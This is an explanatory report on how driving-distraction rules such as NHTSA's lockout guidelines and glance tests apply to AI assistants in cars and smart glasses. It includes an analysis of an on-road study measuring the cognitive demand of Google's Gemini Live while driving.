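# Context-dependent capability lockouts for AI assistants in vehicles and wearables

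## What is a capability lockout, and which assistants does it concern?

A capability lockout is a technical control that turns off or limits some of a device's functions when using them is dangerous, most often while driving. Kim (2026), in *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android*, describes a simple example that Google announced for Android Auto, its software for running phone apps on a car's screen. A parked driver can watch YouTube on the dashboard. When the driver shifts into drive, the video stops, but the audio continues in apps that allow it.

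AI assistants are a harder case. An AI assistant is software built on a large language model that answers questions and carries out tasks for its user. It may run in the car, on a phone linked to the car, or in a wearable such as smart glasses. If a user says, "go through my new emails and answer them", the assistant has to open the mailbox, convey what each message says, find out what the user wants to reply, offer a draft for checking, and send it. A lockout could block the whole request or only some of those steps. The same request could come from a driver parked outside a shop, a driver doing 65 mph, the passenger beside that driver, or a cyclist wearing smart glasses, and what the lockout should block depends on who is asking.

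### Lockouts, warnings, settings and bans

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes voluntary guidelines for carmakers. Its *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction* define locking out as "the disabling of one or more functions or features of a device", so that a driver cannot do the related task while driving. For example, a driver who wants to read an email on the dashboard will have no way to open it.

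A warning leaves the function working. In its safety guide for the Ray-Ban Display glasses, which have a small screen in the lens, Meta tells wearers to use caution when operating a moving vehicle, "such as a car or bicycle", but the screen still works if they ignore the advice. The guide also mentions a driving detection feature that turns the display off at high speed, but the wearer has to switch it on first, so it is a setting rather than a lockout. Even when a protective setting is on by default, users can turn it off in the menu.

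A legal ban applies to the person and doesn't disable the device. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, according to NHTSA, but a driver's phone will still send texts there, and the driver risks a fine only if a police officer notices.

These categories are not always clearly separate. Some lockouts lift as soon as the user presses a button to say "I am not driving" (a passenger declaration). A driver who is willing to lie can bypass such a lockout almost as easily as changing a default setting.

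Developers can also write into an AI assistant's standing instructions that it should keep answers short and not use email while the car is moving. Such an instruction, which had no equivalent in older car electronics, resembles a lockout but is not one. Language models usually follow these instructions, but an insistent or oddly worded request sometimes gets past them. With a lockout, the developer instead cuts the software connection between the assistant and the mailbox whenever the car is in gear, so the assistant cannot read the emails however the request is worded.

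### The three parts of a lockout

Any lockout needs a way to judge the situation from sensor data, a rule that sets which functions are permitted in that situation, and a mechanism that enforces the rule.

For a car, the sensor judgement can be very simple. NHTSA counts a person as driving whenever the engine or motor is on, unless the transmission is in Park. A driver waiting at a red light in Drive is therefore still driving. A manual car has no Park position, so its driver counts as driving unless the parking brake is on, the gearbox is in neutral and the speed is below 5 mph. The car can measure or calculate all of this. A phone or a pair of glasses with no link to the car has to use movement and other clues to infer whether its user is driving, which engineers call context detection. Speed can't distinguish the driver from the front passenger. The device can leave a driver unrestricted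 (a missed driver) or restrict someone who isn't driving (a false lock).

Video can play with picture and sound in Park, but with sound only otherwise. The email request needs a longer rule, because a designer can allow or forbid each step separately and can also choose between speech and screen. Some functions don't need such detailed rules. The NHTSA guidelines use the term "per se lockout" for a function that interferes so inherently with safe driving that no driver should have it while driving.

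A lockout can blank the screen, disable the keyboard, or leave the assistant unconnected to other software. Apple used the last method when it opened CarPlay, its counterpart to Android Auto, to outside chatbots in 2026. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Brings CarPlay Support for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini*, drivers can talk to those apps, but the apps can't control the car or the iPhone.

The three parts are worth keeping separate because each can fail while the other two work. Suppose the driver at 65 mph wants to see those emails. The car correctly detects that it is in Drive, and its rule correctly forbids email text on the dashboard, so the dashboard stays blank. The driver then picks up the phone from the cup holder and reads the emails there. The judgement and the rule were both fine, but the mechanism covered only one of the two screens within reach. The NHTSA guidelines have the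 same limit. Under them, a built-in system should control any phone linked to it, but they do not apply to a phone the driver uses on its own.

### Distraction and its toll

Safety researchers use the term secondary task for anything a driver does with a device that is not needed to drive the car. Such a task can distract in three ways. Visual distraction takes the eyes off the road, manual distraction takes the hands off the wheel, and cognitive distraction takes the mind off driving, even if the eyes and hands stay in place. Operating a screen usually causes both visual and manual distraction, so the combination is commonly called visual-manual distraction.

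Typing an answer to an email involves all three. NHTSA estimates that reading or sending a text takes a driver's eyes off the road for five seconds. A car going 55 mph covers the length of a football field in that time. If the assistant reads the email aloud and takes dictation, the driver's eyes and hands are mostly free again, but the driver still has to follow the message and compose a reply. How much that matters is disputed. The National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving* reports that research finds hands-free phone use little or no safer than hand-held use. That research covers phone calls and may not apply to assistants. If it does, a lockout that only turns text into speech removes less of the danger than one would think.

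The latest official US figures are for 2024. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) reports that crashes involving distracted drivers killed 3,208 people and injured an estimated 315,167, about 8% of all road deaths and 13% of all road injuries. Of those killed, 437 died in crashes where at least one driver was using a cellphone.

The true numbers are probably much higher, because these come from police crash reports. Often the officer's only source is the surviving driver, who has good reason not to admit to texting. If the driver died, there may be no witness at all. Report forms also differ from place to place, some have no field for distraction, and they are slow to catch up with new technology. Some errors may inflate the count instead. NHTSA acknowledges that some states may overreport, and its count includes vague entries such as "careless/inattentive". But in the same research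 note, NHTSA cites a much larger estimate from a study of crash costs by Blincoe and colleagues (2023), who based their distraction rate on observations of people driving in ordinary traffic. They estimated that distraction was involved in 29% of all crashes in 2019 and that those crashes caused 10,546 deaths, roughly three times the police-based count for any year from 2020 to 2024.

Neither figure provides any information about AI assistants. NHTSA's coding list has entries for phones, dashboard controls, eating, smoking and daydreaming, but none for talking to a voice assistant, so the national statistics could not show whether such crashes are rising.

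### What an AI assistant adds

A radio or a navigation screen has a fixed set of functions. Its designers can list them all, test each one on drivers, and lock those that take too long. Much of this depends on the task having a clear end, as entering an address does. *Gemini is here for Android Auto* (Kim, 2025) suggests that drivers use Google's Gemini assistant to learn about St. Louis, brainstorm a gift for a wedding there, and then rehearse the wedding speech, all in one conversation. That task has no obvious end, and different drivers will do it differently.

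An assistant's answers can also distract the driver. A language model can talk for a long time, and Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini AI rollout to cars with Google built-in* (2026) mentions complaints from users that Gemini in Android Auto is "too chatty and often wrong". A wrong answer also takes attention, since the driver has to notice the mistake and correct it. Where there is a screen, an assistant can fill it with whatever the user asks for, such as a recipe, a comparison table or a picture. Unlike the maker of a navigation system, the assistant's maker doesn't know in advance every type of screen a driver might see.

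Assistants can also take actions for the driver. According to Kim, Gemini can send a message from a moving car, revise it on request and translate it. Google has also announced that drivers will be able to order dinner through DoorDash by voice, though Kim adds that the driver confirms the order with a tap, which adds a small visual-manual task to a spoken one. The email example goes only slightly beyond these features. Since November 2025, Google has offered drivers spoken access to Gmail through Android Auto, including a summary of their unread messages.

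Google counted more than 250 million Android Auto-compatible cars in May 2026, though this figure doesn't measure how many drivers talk to the assistant. *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) reported in October that Google was adding Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data, to Android Auto and to cars with Google's software built in. Smart glasses are a far smaller market. The analyst firm Omdia counted 8.7 million pairs of AI glasses shipped in 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market*, 2026). It counted another 4.2 million in the first half of 2026 (Telecompaper, *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*).

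### When the car does some of the driving

Some cars now steer and brake for themselves part of the time, which makes it harder to say who is driving. Engineers grade this automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and Levels 2 and 3 matter here. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to step in. At Level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person in the driver's seat only has to take over when the car signals them to.

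At Level 2, the driver must still watch the road, so the reason for locking out new emails is the same as in an ordinary car. At Level 3, the driver may look away, so the case for blocking emails is weaker, though the car could require the driver to take over in the middle of a reply. NHTSA's definition of driving does not distinguish the two levels, because it depends on the motor and the gear selector, and the car is in Drive at both.

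### One request, four people

No regulator has settled how an assistant should handle the request "go through my new emails and answer them". The table gives one sensible set of rules for a car without automation and for glasses with a display.

| Who asks | What the device can observe | What a sensible rule might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Parked driver | The car is in Park | Everything, including text on the screen and typing |
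| Moving driver | The car is in Drive | Short spoken summaries, one message at a time, and brief dictated replies. No text on the screen. Anything longer waits as a draft until the car is in Park |
| Front passenger | The car is in Drive, and the voice may be coming from the passenger's side | Everything on the passenger's own phone. On the shared screen and speakers, the same as for the moving driver |
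| Cyclist with smart glasses | The glasses are moving at bicycle speed | The sender and subject of a message, spoken, if the rider asks. A blank display, and no replies until the rider stops |

A parked driver is the easy case, as long as the car is in Park and not just stopped. A driver who starts reading email at a red light may still be reading when the light turns green.

People will argue most about the row for the moving driver. Someone who takes the National Safety Council's view of hands-free calls would block the emails altogether, because using speech doesn't remove the cognitive distraction. Someone else could answer that a driver who can't hear an email will pick up the phone and read it, which is worse. Which of them is right depends on how distracting the spoken version is and how many drivers would reach for the phone. Sending deserves extra caution in any case, because a driver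 can't proofread a reply or take it back if it goes to the wrong person.

With passengers, the difficulty is mostly in using sensors to judge who is asking. A rule that checks only the gear selector treats everyone in the car as the driver and produces a false lock every time a passenger asks. But the driver can also hear emails read to a passenger over the car's speakers and see a reply on the central screen. Using the passenger's own phone avoids both problems, if the phone can detect that it belongs to the passenger.

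A cyclist has no gear selector, and bicycle speeds overlap with those of a runner, a bus in traffic or a car looking for a parking space. Meta's driving detection responds to "high speed motion", but the safety guide gives no threshold, so a rider may well be too slow to trigger it. When triggered, it switches the glasses to audio only, which helps only if they have a display. Tang (2026) put the share of AI glasses without a display at 96% in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*. For nearly all riders who wear AI glasses, a lockout would therefore have to limit what the assistant says and does, while the rider also needs to hear traffic.

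## What do the driver-distraction guidelines say should be locked?

NHTSA planned its guidelines in three phases. Phase 1 covers screens and controls built into the car, Phase 2 was to cover phones and other devices people bring with them, and Phase 3 was to cover voice. NHTSA has finalized only Phase 1, which it issued in April 2013 and which is voluntary for carmakers (NHTSA, 2013). The agency decided against a binding safety standard, arguing that in-car electronics were changing fast, that distraction needed more research, and that drivers differ so much that a repeatable test is hard to write.

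NHTSA's Phase 1 guidelines recommend locking every function on a fixed list of per se lockouts, regardless of test results. They also recommend locking any other task that the driver does by looking and touching if it fails a test of how long it keeps the driver's eyes off the road.

Both rules apply while the person is driving. NHTSA rejected a 5 mph threshold for deciding when someone is driving because it worried that a driver absorbed in a screen could let the car creep into a pedestrian, or could switch attention back to the road too suddenly when the light turned green. The federal texting rule for commercial drivers is more lenient in one respect, since it doesn't count someone who has pulled over and stopped safely as driving. But a car can't easily detect whether it is on the roadside or in a traffic lane, so NHTSA used Park as a proxy for being safely stopped.

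### The per se lockouts

The list in the NHTSA text has six entries:

- Any function that its maker did not intend for use while driving.
- Typing by hand for messages, other communication or web browsing. Dialling a phone number doesn't count as typing.
- Video. Reversing cameras, flat navigation maps that the driver has asked for, and images that a federal safety standard requires are exempt.
- Still pictures and graphics unrelated to driving. A picture may appear if it helps the driver choose something, such as music, and vanishes once the driver has chosen. Logos and standard icons are exempt.
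- Text that scrolls by itself, at a pace the driver doesn't control.
- Text for reading, if it comes from a book, a newspaper or magazine, a web page, social media, an advertisement, or a message such as an email.

Some of the exemptions have exact limits. For example, after the driver shifts out of reverse, the rear camera picture may stay on until the car reaches 10 mph, travels 10 metres, or has been out of reverse for 10 seconds, whichever happens first.

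The guidelines relax only some of the locks for passengers. A front passenger may type on the car's screen as long as the car can stop the driver from doing so. Video, pictures, scrolling text and reading material have to stay off any screen that a belted driver can see, even if the passenger asked for them. The guidelines don't cover screens entirely behind the front seats.

The wording is inconsistent on whether the guidelines cover a front passenger's own screen. They apply to devices that the driver can reach "and" see, but the heading above that sentence has "or", and the notice that NHTSA published with the guidelines uses "and/or". It is therefore unclear whether they cover a screen that the driver can see but not reach. This matters less for video, because the video entry on the list mentions only whether the driver can see the display.

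### How the glance test works

For anything not on the list, a tester must first define the task by its starting screen, goal and end. Entering an address is one task, even if the city, street and number are entered separately, because nobody would be satisfied with stopping halfway. Picking a restaurant from a list and then reserving a table there are two tasks, because each achieves something by itself. The division matters because each task gets its own time allowance.

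Carmakers can choose between two tests. One uses a driving simulator and 24 drivers, six from each of four age groups, half men and half women. None may be familiar with the device beforehand. They practise until they feel comfortable, then follow about 70 metres behind another car at 50 mph on a straight road and do the task once while an eye tracker or a camera records where they look.

The task has to meet three criteria, and at least 21 of the 24 drivers must satisfy each one:

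- No more than 15% of the driver's glances away from the road last longer than 2 seconds.
- The driver's average glance away from the road lasts 2 seconds or less.
- All the driver's glances away from the road add up to 12 seconds or less. This sum is the total eyes-off-road time.

The 15% rule confused readers, so NHTSA (2014) added a table to show how it works. Testers take 15% of the number of glances and round up to the next whole number. A driver who looks away two to six times may have one long glance, and a driver who looks away seven to thirteen times may have two.

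Suppose a driver picks a restaurant from a list on the dashboard and looks away nine times, for 1.2, 1.6, 2.3, 0.9, 1.4, 2.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8 seconds. Two glances are longer than 2 seconds, which is acceptable because 15% of nine is 1.35, rounded up to two. The average of about 1.4 seconds is also acceptable. But the total is 12.4 seconds, so the driver fails the third criterion. Without the last glance, the total would have been 11.6 seconds and the driver would have met all three.

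The task stays available if no more than three of the 24 drivers go over 12 seconds. If a fourth does, NHTSA recommends locking it. Each criterion is counted separately, so the task would pass even if three drivers failed on long glances and three others on the total, leaving only 18 who met every criterion.

Despite the two-second limit, none of the three criteria directly limits how long a single glance can last. A driver could pass by looking away six times, five times for half a second and once for 9.5 seconds. The total is exactly 12 seconds, the average is exactly 2 seconds, and the rounding rule permits one long glance in six. At 50 mph, the driver would cover about 700 feet during the long glance without looking at the road. Few people would look away for that long in a simulator, and a task that led many of them to do so would probably fail the limit on total glance time.

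### The occlusion test

In the other test, the driver sits in a stationary car or a mock-up and wears goggles that alternate between clear and opaque every 1.5 seconds until the task is done. The clear periods represent glances at the screen, and the opaque periods represent looking back at the road. Drivers may keep pressing buttons while they can't see.

Each of the 24 drivers does the task five times, and the tester averages each driver's time with clear goggles. At least 21 drivers must average 12 seconds or less, which is eight clear periods. A driver who needs 7, 8, 8, 9 and 7 periods averages 11.7 seconds and passes. NHTSA first proposed a limit of 9 seconds but raised it after its research found that time with clear goggles matches total eyes-off-road time almost one to one.

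Both tests count only attempts without errors. If a driver has to go back or delete something, the tester discards that attempt and, in the simulator, replaces the driver. NHTSA separately recommends locking any task in which more than half of the attempts contain an error. Below that level, a task can pass based on its error-free attempts alone, even if many drivers in traffic would take extra seconds to correct mistakes.

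NHTSA found that drivers can open a phone, dial up to seven digits and press "send" without exceeding the guidelines' limits, so an emergency call to 911 stays within them. When it proposed the guidelines, NHTSA (2012) expected them to deter ten-digit dialling and typing in a destination.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction* (2026) describes a plan to test CarPlay, Android Auto and carmakers' own systems with the same occlusion goggles, using 24 people per system and six to nine tasks. Another 72 drivers would then try some of the tasks on a closed track in Utah. Thirteen years after Phase 1 came out, NHTSA is still finding out which common tasks on CarPlay and Android Auto comply with it.

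### Older and foreign guidelines

NHTSA did not start from scratch. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, then a trade group for large carmakers, had its own guidelines, and its members had committed themselves to following them. The 2006 version that NHTSA worked from already had a two-second glance criterion and already recommended against showing drivers video or automatically scrolling text. NHTSA carried most of the Alliance's recommendations over unchanged and was stricter on a few points, which the table sets out:

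| | Carmakers' Alliance (2006) | NHTSA Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total eyes-off-road time per task | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Time with clear goggles per task | 15 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate limit on the share of long glances | No | Yes |
| Per se lockout of typing, pictures and reading matter | No | Yes |
| Binding | No, a pledge by members | No |

NHTSA said its time limits were stricter because they corrected a statistical error in the Alliance's work. Both sets of limits use tuning a car radio by hand as the benchmark, on the principle that no task should distract a driver more than that.

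The 2004 Japanese industry guidelines instead limit how much text a screen may show at one time, to about 30 characters. NHTSA used the same number in its proposal, which drew criticism. The Alliance pointed out that 30 Japanese characters can convey far more than 30 English letters, and gave the example of a 30-character news item that came to 133 characters in translation. At a workshop, James Foley of Toyota showed an ordinary satellite-radio screen whose six preset buttons, at five characters each, used up the whole allowance and left no room for a song title.

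In the final version, NHTSA dropped the character limit, banned certain kinds of text entirely, and made all other text subject to the glance and occlusion tests. This change matters for AI assistants because an answer a language model has just written is not clearly one of the banned kinds.

The European counterpart is the European Statement of Principles, which the European Commission adopted as a recommendation, so it doesn't bind carmakers either. EU law does require new car models to have a system that warns drivers who look away for too long, but the warning doesn't lock the function on the screen.

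### Objections to the limits

Carmakers objected most to the per se list. Mercedes-Benz called the concept unsound because it was not based on data. Ford argued that a separate lockout for text messages was unnecessary because texting would fail the glance limits anyway. NHTSA answered that some activities can't be timed. Watching a video, for example, has no natural end, so any duration a tester recorded would be arbitrary. The agency added that a few activities that can be timed, such as texting, should still be locked while the car is moving as a matter of public policy.

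Some commenters made a more basic complaint about the 12-second limit, that NHTSA had not shown tasks above 12 seconds to be less safe than tasks below. Others wanted stricter criteria. NHTSA argued that research links looking away from the road to crash risk, while other measures, such as how well a driver stays in the lane, have no such established link. This is a good reason to measure glances, but it doesn't support 12 seconds in particular, a figure that comes from radio tuning. A carmaker can use the limit to judge whether a task is about as distracting as tuning a radio, which drivers have done for decades, but not how dangerous that is.

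The research was thin. NHTSA relied heavily on the 100-Car Study, which recorded volunteers in ordinary traffic. The National Safety Council objected that the study's risk estimates came from extremely few crashes, and Toyota noted that it ended in 2005, before much of the technology existed. NHTSA conceded both points but replied that these were the best estimates available for cars and that it didn't want to wait for a larger study then under way.

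Carmakers also raised the issue of cost. Toyota said that most of its in-car devices would fail the proposed guidelines, and Chrysler expected to have to change most of its systems. NHTSA thought that cars already meeting the Alliance's rules would be close to passing, and that carmakers could make any changes when they next redesigned a model.

A newer objection concerns fixed limits in general. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that tests cars, commented that thresholds such as total eyes-off-road time may not reflect how drivers pace themselves and break tasks into pieces. Under that threshold, a driver can pass after looking away for 11 seconds of a busy half-minute, but fail after 13 seconds of short glances spread over five minutes. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to study more flexible restrictions, which might also control the pace of a task.

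It also repeated a 2012 warning from the Alliance and Toyota that drivers who find the car too restrictive may pick up their phones instead. NHTSA had replied at the time that it saw no evidence for this. It argued that carmakers were rapidly improving hands-free and voice functions, so drivers would have little reason to go back to a handheld phone for the few functions the car locked. NHTSA may well have been right, but it was counting on voice to make the screen lockouts tolerable, and it had no guidelines for voice.

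### Phones: a proposal from 2016

NHTSA (2016) proposed the second phase in December of that year. It noted that a driver who sends or receives a text on a handheld phone looks away for 23 seconds in total on average, nearly twice the Phase 1 limit. (This seems to add up every glance for one message, which would explain why it is so much higher than the five seconds that NHTSA usually quotes.)

The proposal has two parts. First, phones and cars should be easy to pair, so that the driver operates the phone through the car's own screen. If that screen follows Phase 1, the same lockouts then apply to the phone's functions. Second, phones that aren't paired, because the car is too old or the driver doesn't bother, should have a Driver Mode, a simplified interface that locks whatever Phase 1 would lock.

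Ideally, Driver Mode would turn on automatically when the phone detects that its user is driving, and stay off for passengers. In 2016, NHTSA judged that the technology for telling drivers from passengers still needed refinement. Until it was ready, the agency would accept a mode that users turn on by hand, which a driver could leave off.

The electronics industry quickly objected. In February 2017, the Consumer Technology Association wrote to the new administration asking it to review the proposal (Santa, 2017, *DOT, OMB Should Carefully Review NHTSA Distracted Driving Guidelines, Says CTA*).

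The 2016 guidelines are still a proposal. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in February, describes them as something the agency "proposed" and announces a new study of drive modes on phones. The researchers plan to recruit up to 96 drivers, who will use phones with and without a drive mode on a test track or a course of traffic cones. They also want to learn how much drive modes differ from each other, how well they comply with the guidelines, and what makes people willing to use them. NHTSA is probably not about to enforce the guidelines, since it is still studying these questions.

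According to the same notice, the proposal contributed to the spread of CarPlay and Android Auto. Both were on the market before December 2016, so the proposal can only be partly responsible, but they do work roughly as the pairing recommendation described. Nothing comparable happened for devices that aren't connected to a car. No final NHTSA guideline covers an unconnected phone or a pair of smart glasses.

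### Voice: the phase that never came

NHTSA never published the third phase of its distraction guidelines, on voice interfaces. The February notice on drive modes lists the agency's 2013 and 2014 distraction documents and its 2016 proposal, but no guidelines for voice.

NHTSA knew early on that it would need a guideline for voice systems. In 2012 Consumers Union, the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, predicted that carmakers would respond to screen lockouts by moving messages and social media to speech, and that drivers might face "a constant and continuous audio stream". General Motors took the opposite view and asked NHTSA to include voice straight away, because speaking to a car can reduce the time drivers spend looking at it. NHTSA shared the worry about cognitive distraction but said it did not yet know how to set a limit.

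NHTSA expected to combine glance counts with a detection response task, in which the driver presses a switch whenever a small signal occurs. Glance counts alone reveal little about a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, whereas slow or missed responses suggest that the driver's mind is busy. The agency still had to choose among the many versions of this test and find out how people score on it while tuning a radio. It also had to decide whether to test speech recognition and menu design separately.

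NHTSA is still gathering data in 2026. Its *Agency Information Collection* (2026) proposes a simulator study of 144 drivers, 24 for each of six voice systems, including Android Auto, CarPlay and Google's built-in software. Each driver would do three tasks by voice and the same three by touchscreen, plus one task by voice alone, and would take a detection response task with signals they can feel. A typical task is to navigate to a grocery store and add a stop at a petrol station. In a later notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction*, NHTSA reported four public comments and said it would submit the plan to the White House budget office for approval.

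Consumer Reports (2026), one of the commenters, found three weaknesses in the February plan. First, the plan did not mention a drive without any added task, so the results could show whether voice is better or worse than a touchscreen, but not how much either adds to the demands of ordinary driving. Second, it did not ask drivers how demanding they found each task, so it could not identify tasks that feel manageable but are demanding by other measures. Third, all the drivers would be trained and would use systems they already knew, though NHTSA's earlier research had found that people often have trouble with voice control and that error-free trials are unrepresentative. Adding a petrol station to a route also has a clear end, unlike a long conversation with an AI assistant.

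Almost no guidelines currently apply to spoken assistants. Phase 1 excludes the spoken parts of an interface and defines reading as taking in text by eye, so an assistant can read aloud any number of full emails that NHTSA would not allow on the dashboard. The guidelines don't limit how long the assistant may talk, how complicated the subject may be, or how often it may ask the driver something. Almost the only recommendation about sound is that the volume should not mask warnings or distract the driver, and should go all the way down to mute.

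### Six assistant functions under the rules

The table shows how Phase 1 applies to an assistant running in the car or on a linked phone while the car is in Drive. If a function uses both speech and a screen, each has its own status.

| Function | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers a question aloud | Not covered | Phase 1 leaves out speech, whatever the length or subject |
| The assistant shows its answer as text | Testable, in some cases locked | Short text may pass the tests. Text taken from a web page, an article or a message is a per se lockout, and so is text that scrolls by itself |
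| The assistant generates a picture | Locked | Pictures unrelated to driving are a per se lockout, with a narrow exception for choosing from a menu |
| The driver dictates a message | Speech not covered, displayed draft locked | Messaging, as NHTSA defines it, means typing or reading. The draft on the screen is a message to be read |
| The driver types a question to the assistant | Probably locked | Typing for "other communication" or web browsing is a per se lockout, and a chatbot resembles both |
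| The driver orders dinner aloud and confirms with a tap | Speech not covered, tap testable | One tap should pass easily. Checking a long order on the screen first may not |

The displayed answer is the hardest to classify. Text written by a language model is not a web page, even if the model read web pages to write it. If a carmaker treats the answer as ordinary text, the tests determine how long it can be. The Alliance cited a simulator study in which drivers read 170 characters in 11 seconds. At that speed, they could read roughly 185 characters, or about 30 words, in 12 seconds. Most chatbot answers are much longer. Many chatbots also display answers as they generate them, and once the text moves up the screen on its own, it closely resembles the scrolling text on the per se list.

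The driver may dictate a message of any length but may not look at it before sending it, so the only way to check it is to have the assistant read it back. This keeps the driver's eyes on the road but makes the conversation longer.

Under NHTSA's definition of a task, a driver who chains requests can look away from the road for longer. If a driver asks the assistant to find a restaurant, reserve a table and set the route, and confirms each step on the screen, each step has its own goal and so counts as a separate task with a 12-second limit. The driver could look away for a total of 36 seconds without any task failing. In 2013 a driver had to work through such steps one by one, and the effort probably discouraged many people, but an assistant can line them up after a single sentence.

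## How distracting is talking to an AI assistant while driving?

Talking to an AI assistant seems to occupy a driver's mind about as much as a hands-free phone call. This is the main result of the most direct test so far, a January 2026 on-road study of Google's Gemini Live. Whether it is reassuring depends on how dangerous hands-free calls are, which researchers have disagreed about for about two decades.

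### Measuring a busy mind

Researchers measure cognitive distraction with the detection response task, which NHTSA plans to include in its study of voice systems. The driver gets a signal every three to five seconds and responds by pressing a small switch on one finger (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018, *Detection-Response Task*). A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal starts is a hit, and anything else is a miss. Researchers run the test with and without the secondary task and compare the results.

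The signal can be a light in the car, a light on a headband, or a vibration on the collarbone. Vibration works best for tasks that involve a screen, because a driver looking at the screen could miss a light just by looking the wrong way. The test has an international standard (ISO, 2016).

The test is itself a secondary task, and Stojmenova and Sodnik found that drivers in a simulator held their speed less steadily while doing it. Results from different studies are also hard to compare, because signal strength varies and people notice stronger signals more easily. A miss rate of 40% is therefore informative only when compared with other rates from the same study.

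An early validation study, *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, gives some idea of what a large difference looks like. Fifteen people drove on real roads while repeating numbers they heard. When they had to repeat the previous number instead of the latest one, they missed 5% more signals and responded 0.135 seconds more slowly.

### Gemini Live on public roads

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release version of Gemini Live, the conversational mode of Google's assistant, through Android Auto. Three of the five authors work for Exponent, a consulting firm, and two work for Google. Google paid for the study, helped plan it, and took part in the decision to submit it for publication.

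The researchers recruited 32 drivers around Bowie, Maryland, aiming for a final group of 24. They excluded six, for reasons that included poor driving, equipment failure and leaving early. That leaves 26, but the paper describes a group of 24 and doesn't account for the other two. The group had three women and three men in each of four age ranges from 18 to 60. All of them already used a voice assistant at least three times a week.

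Each person drove a Chevrolet Trailblazer for a little over an hour, wearing eye-tracking glasses and a vibrating device on the collarbone. The route avoided highways and had few stop signs or traffic lights, and the speed limit never exceeded 45 mph. Along the way, the drivers did five tasks:

- **Route guidance.** The driver followed a map on the car's screen for five minutes with the spoken directions off. This was the low-load baseline, and the map stayed on during all the other tasks.
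- **Hands-free call.** The driver talked to an experimenter for about a minute and a half.
- **Single-turn Gemini Live.** The driver asked one thing and got one answer.
- **Multi-turn Gemini Live.** The driver and the assistant went back and forth at least twice, and continued until the driver was satisfied.
- **Memory task.** The driver heard a sum such as "6/3 + 1 = 3", judged it true or false, and then heard a short word. After two to five rounds, the driver had to recall the words in order. This was the high-load benchmark.

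Drivers could choose what to talk about on the phone and with Gemini. To start Gemini Live, they had to tap the screen twice.

| Task | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route guidance | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Single-turn Gemini Live | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
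| Multi-turn Gemini Live | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
| Memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

Both kinds of Gemini conversation and the phone call raised the miss rate by 14 to 16 percentage points above route guidance. Drivers also responded more slowly, taking 0.99 seconds during multi-turn conversations compared with 0.89 seconds during route guidance. At 45 mph, a car covers about seven feet in that extra tenth of a second.

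Longer conversations were no more demanding than short ones. Monk and colleagues found no increase in missed signals over as many as 14 turns or six minutes. This eases the worry that an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant wears the driver down, at least for conversations of a few minutes.

When asked after each task, the typical driver strongly disagreed that using either Gemini or route guidance had taken a lot of mental effort, even though drivers missed 50% more signals with Gemini. Drivers are therefore probably poor judges of when a conversation is taking too much of their attention.

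### Why the researchers discount total glance time

The average glance at the screen was well under two seconds in every task, but only single-turn Gemini Live met NHTSA's 12-second criterion for total eyes-off-road time. Multi-turn Gemini and the phone call met only the older 20-second limit from the carmakers' Alliance.

Monk and colleagues argue that the total time spent looking away from the road matters less for speech, because it grows with the length of the task. Route guidance had the highest total because it lasted five minutes. They add that drivers looked at the road for long stretches between glances. Earlier research suggests that about six seconds is enough to rebuild a picture of the traffic, and the average look at the road was longer than that in four of the five tasks.

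They are right that a fixed total doesn't suit tasks of every length, but adjusting for length makes single-turn Gemini look worse. These tasks lasted 35 seconds on average, and drivers spent about 16% of that time looking at the screen, compared with 5 or 6% during route guidance and about 8% during multi-turn conversations. Single-turn Gemini was also the only task in which drivers looked at the road for less than six seconds between glances. The two taps needed to start it are a likely reason, since they take up a larger part of a short task. If so, a wake word could remove much of the problem.

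The glance figures are also limited because the researchers counted only glances at the car's screen, not at anything else in the car. The screen always showed the map, so some of the glances during Gemini conversations were for navigation.

### Does the study show that Gemini Live is safe?

Monk and colleagues conclude that voice assistants like Gemini Live place demands on drivers comparable to "established, low-risk hands-free benchmarks, supporting their safe deployment". The data support the comparison with phone calls fairly well. The margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so Gemini could be somewhat more or less demanding than a call, but a very large difference is unlikely. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that the detection response task is better at separating very easy tasks from very hard ones than at ranking those in between. Loew, Forster and colleagues,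 in *Does it deliver what it promises?*, also point to a lack of standardised, unambiguous methods for measuring how speech assistants affect drivers.

The comparison with the memory task is weaker. The paper says that the memory task "imposed higher cognitive demand than both Gemini Live interaction modes", but its table of comparisons supports this only for multi-turn conversations. Participants missed 44.5% of signals during single-turn conversations and 52.3% during the memory task, which is not a statistically significant difference. Making ten comparisons raises the chance of a fluke result, so the researchers corrected for this. The corrected p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the tasks were equally demanding) is about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A 35-second task also leaves time for only about nine signals, so the estimate is noisy. Single-turn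 Gemini is probably somewhat less demanding than the memory task, but the study doesn't establish this.

Response times don't resolve the question either, because they didn't differ significantly between any of the voice tasks and the memory task. They are also hard to interpret when drivers miss this many signals, since a missed signal has no response time.

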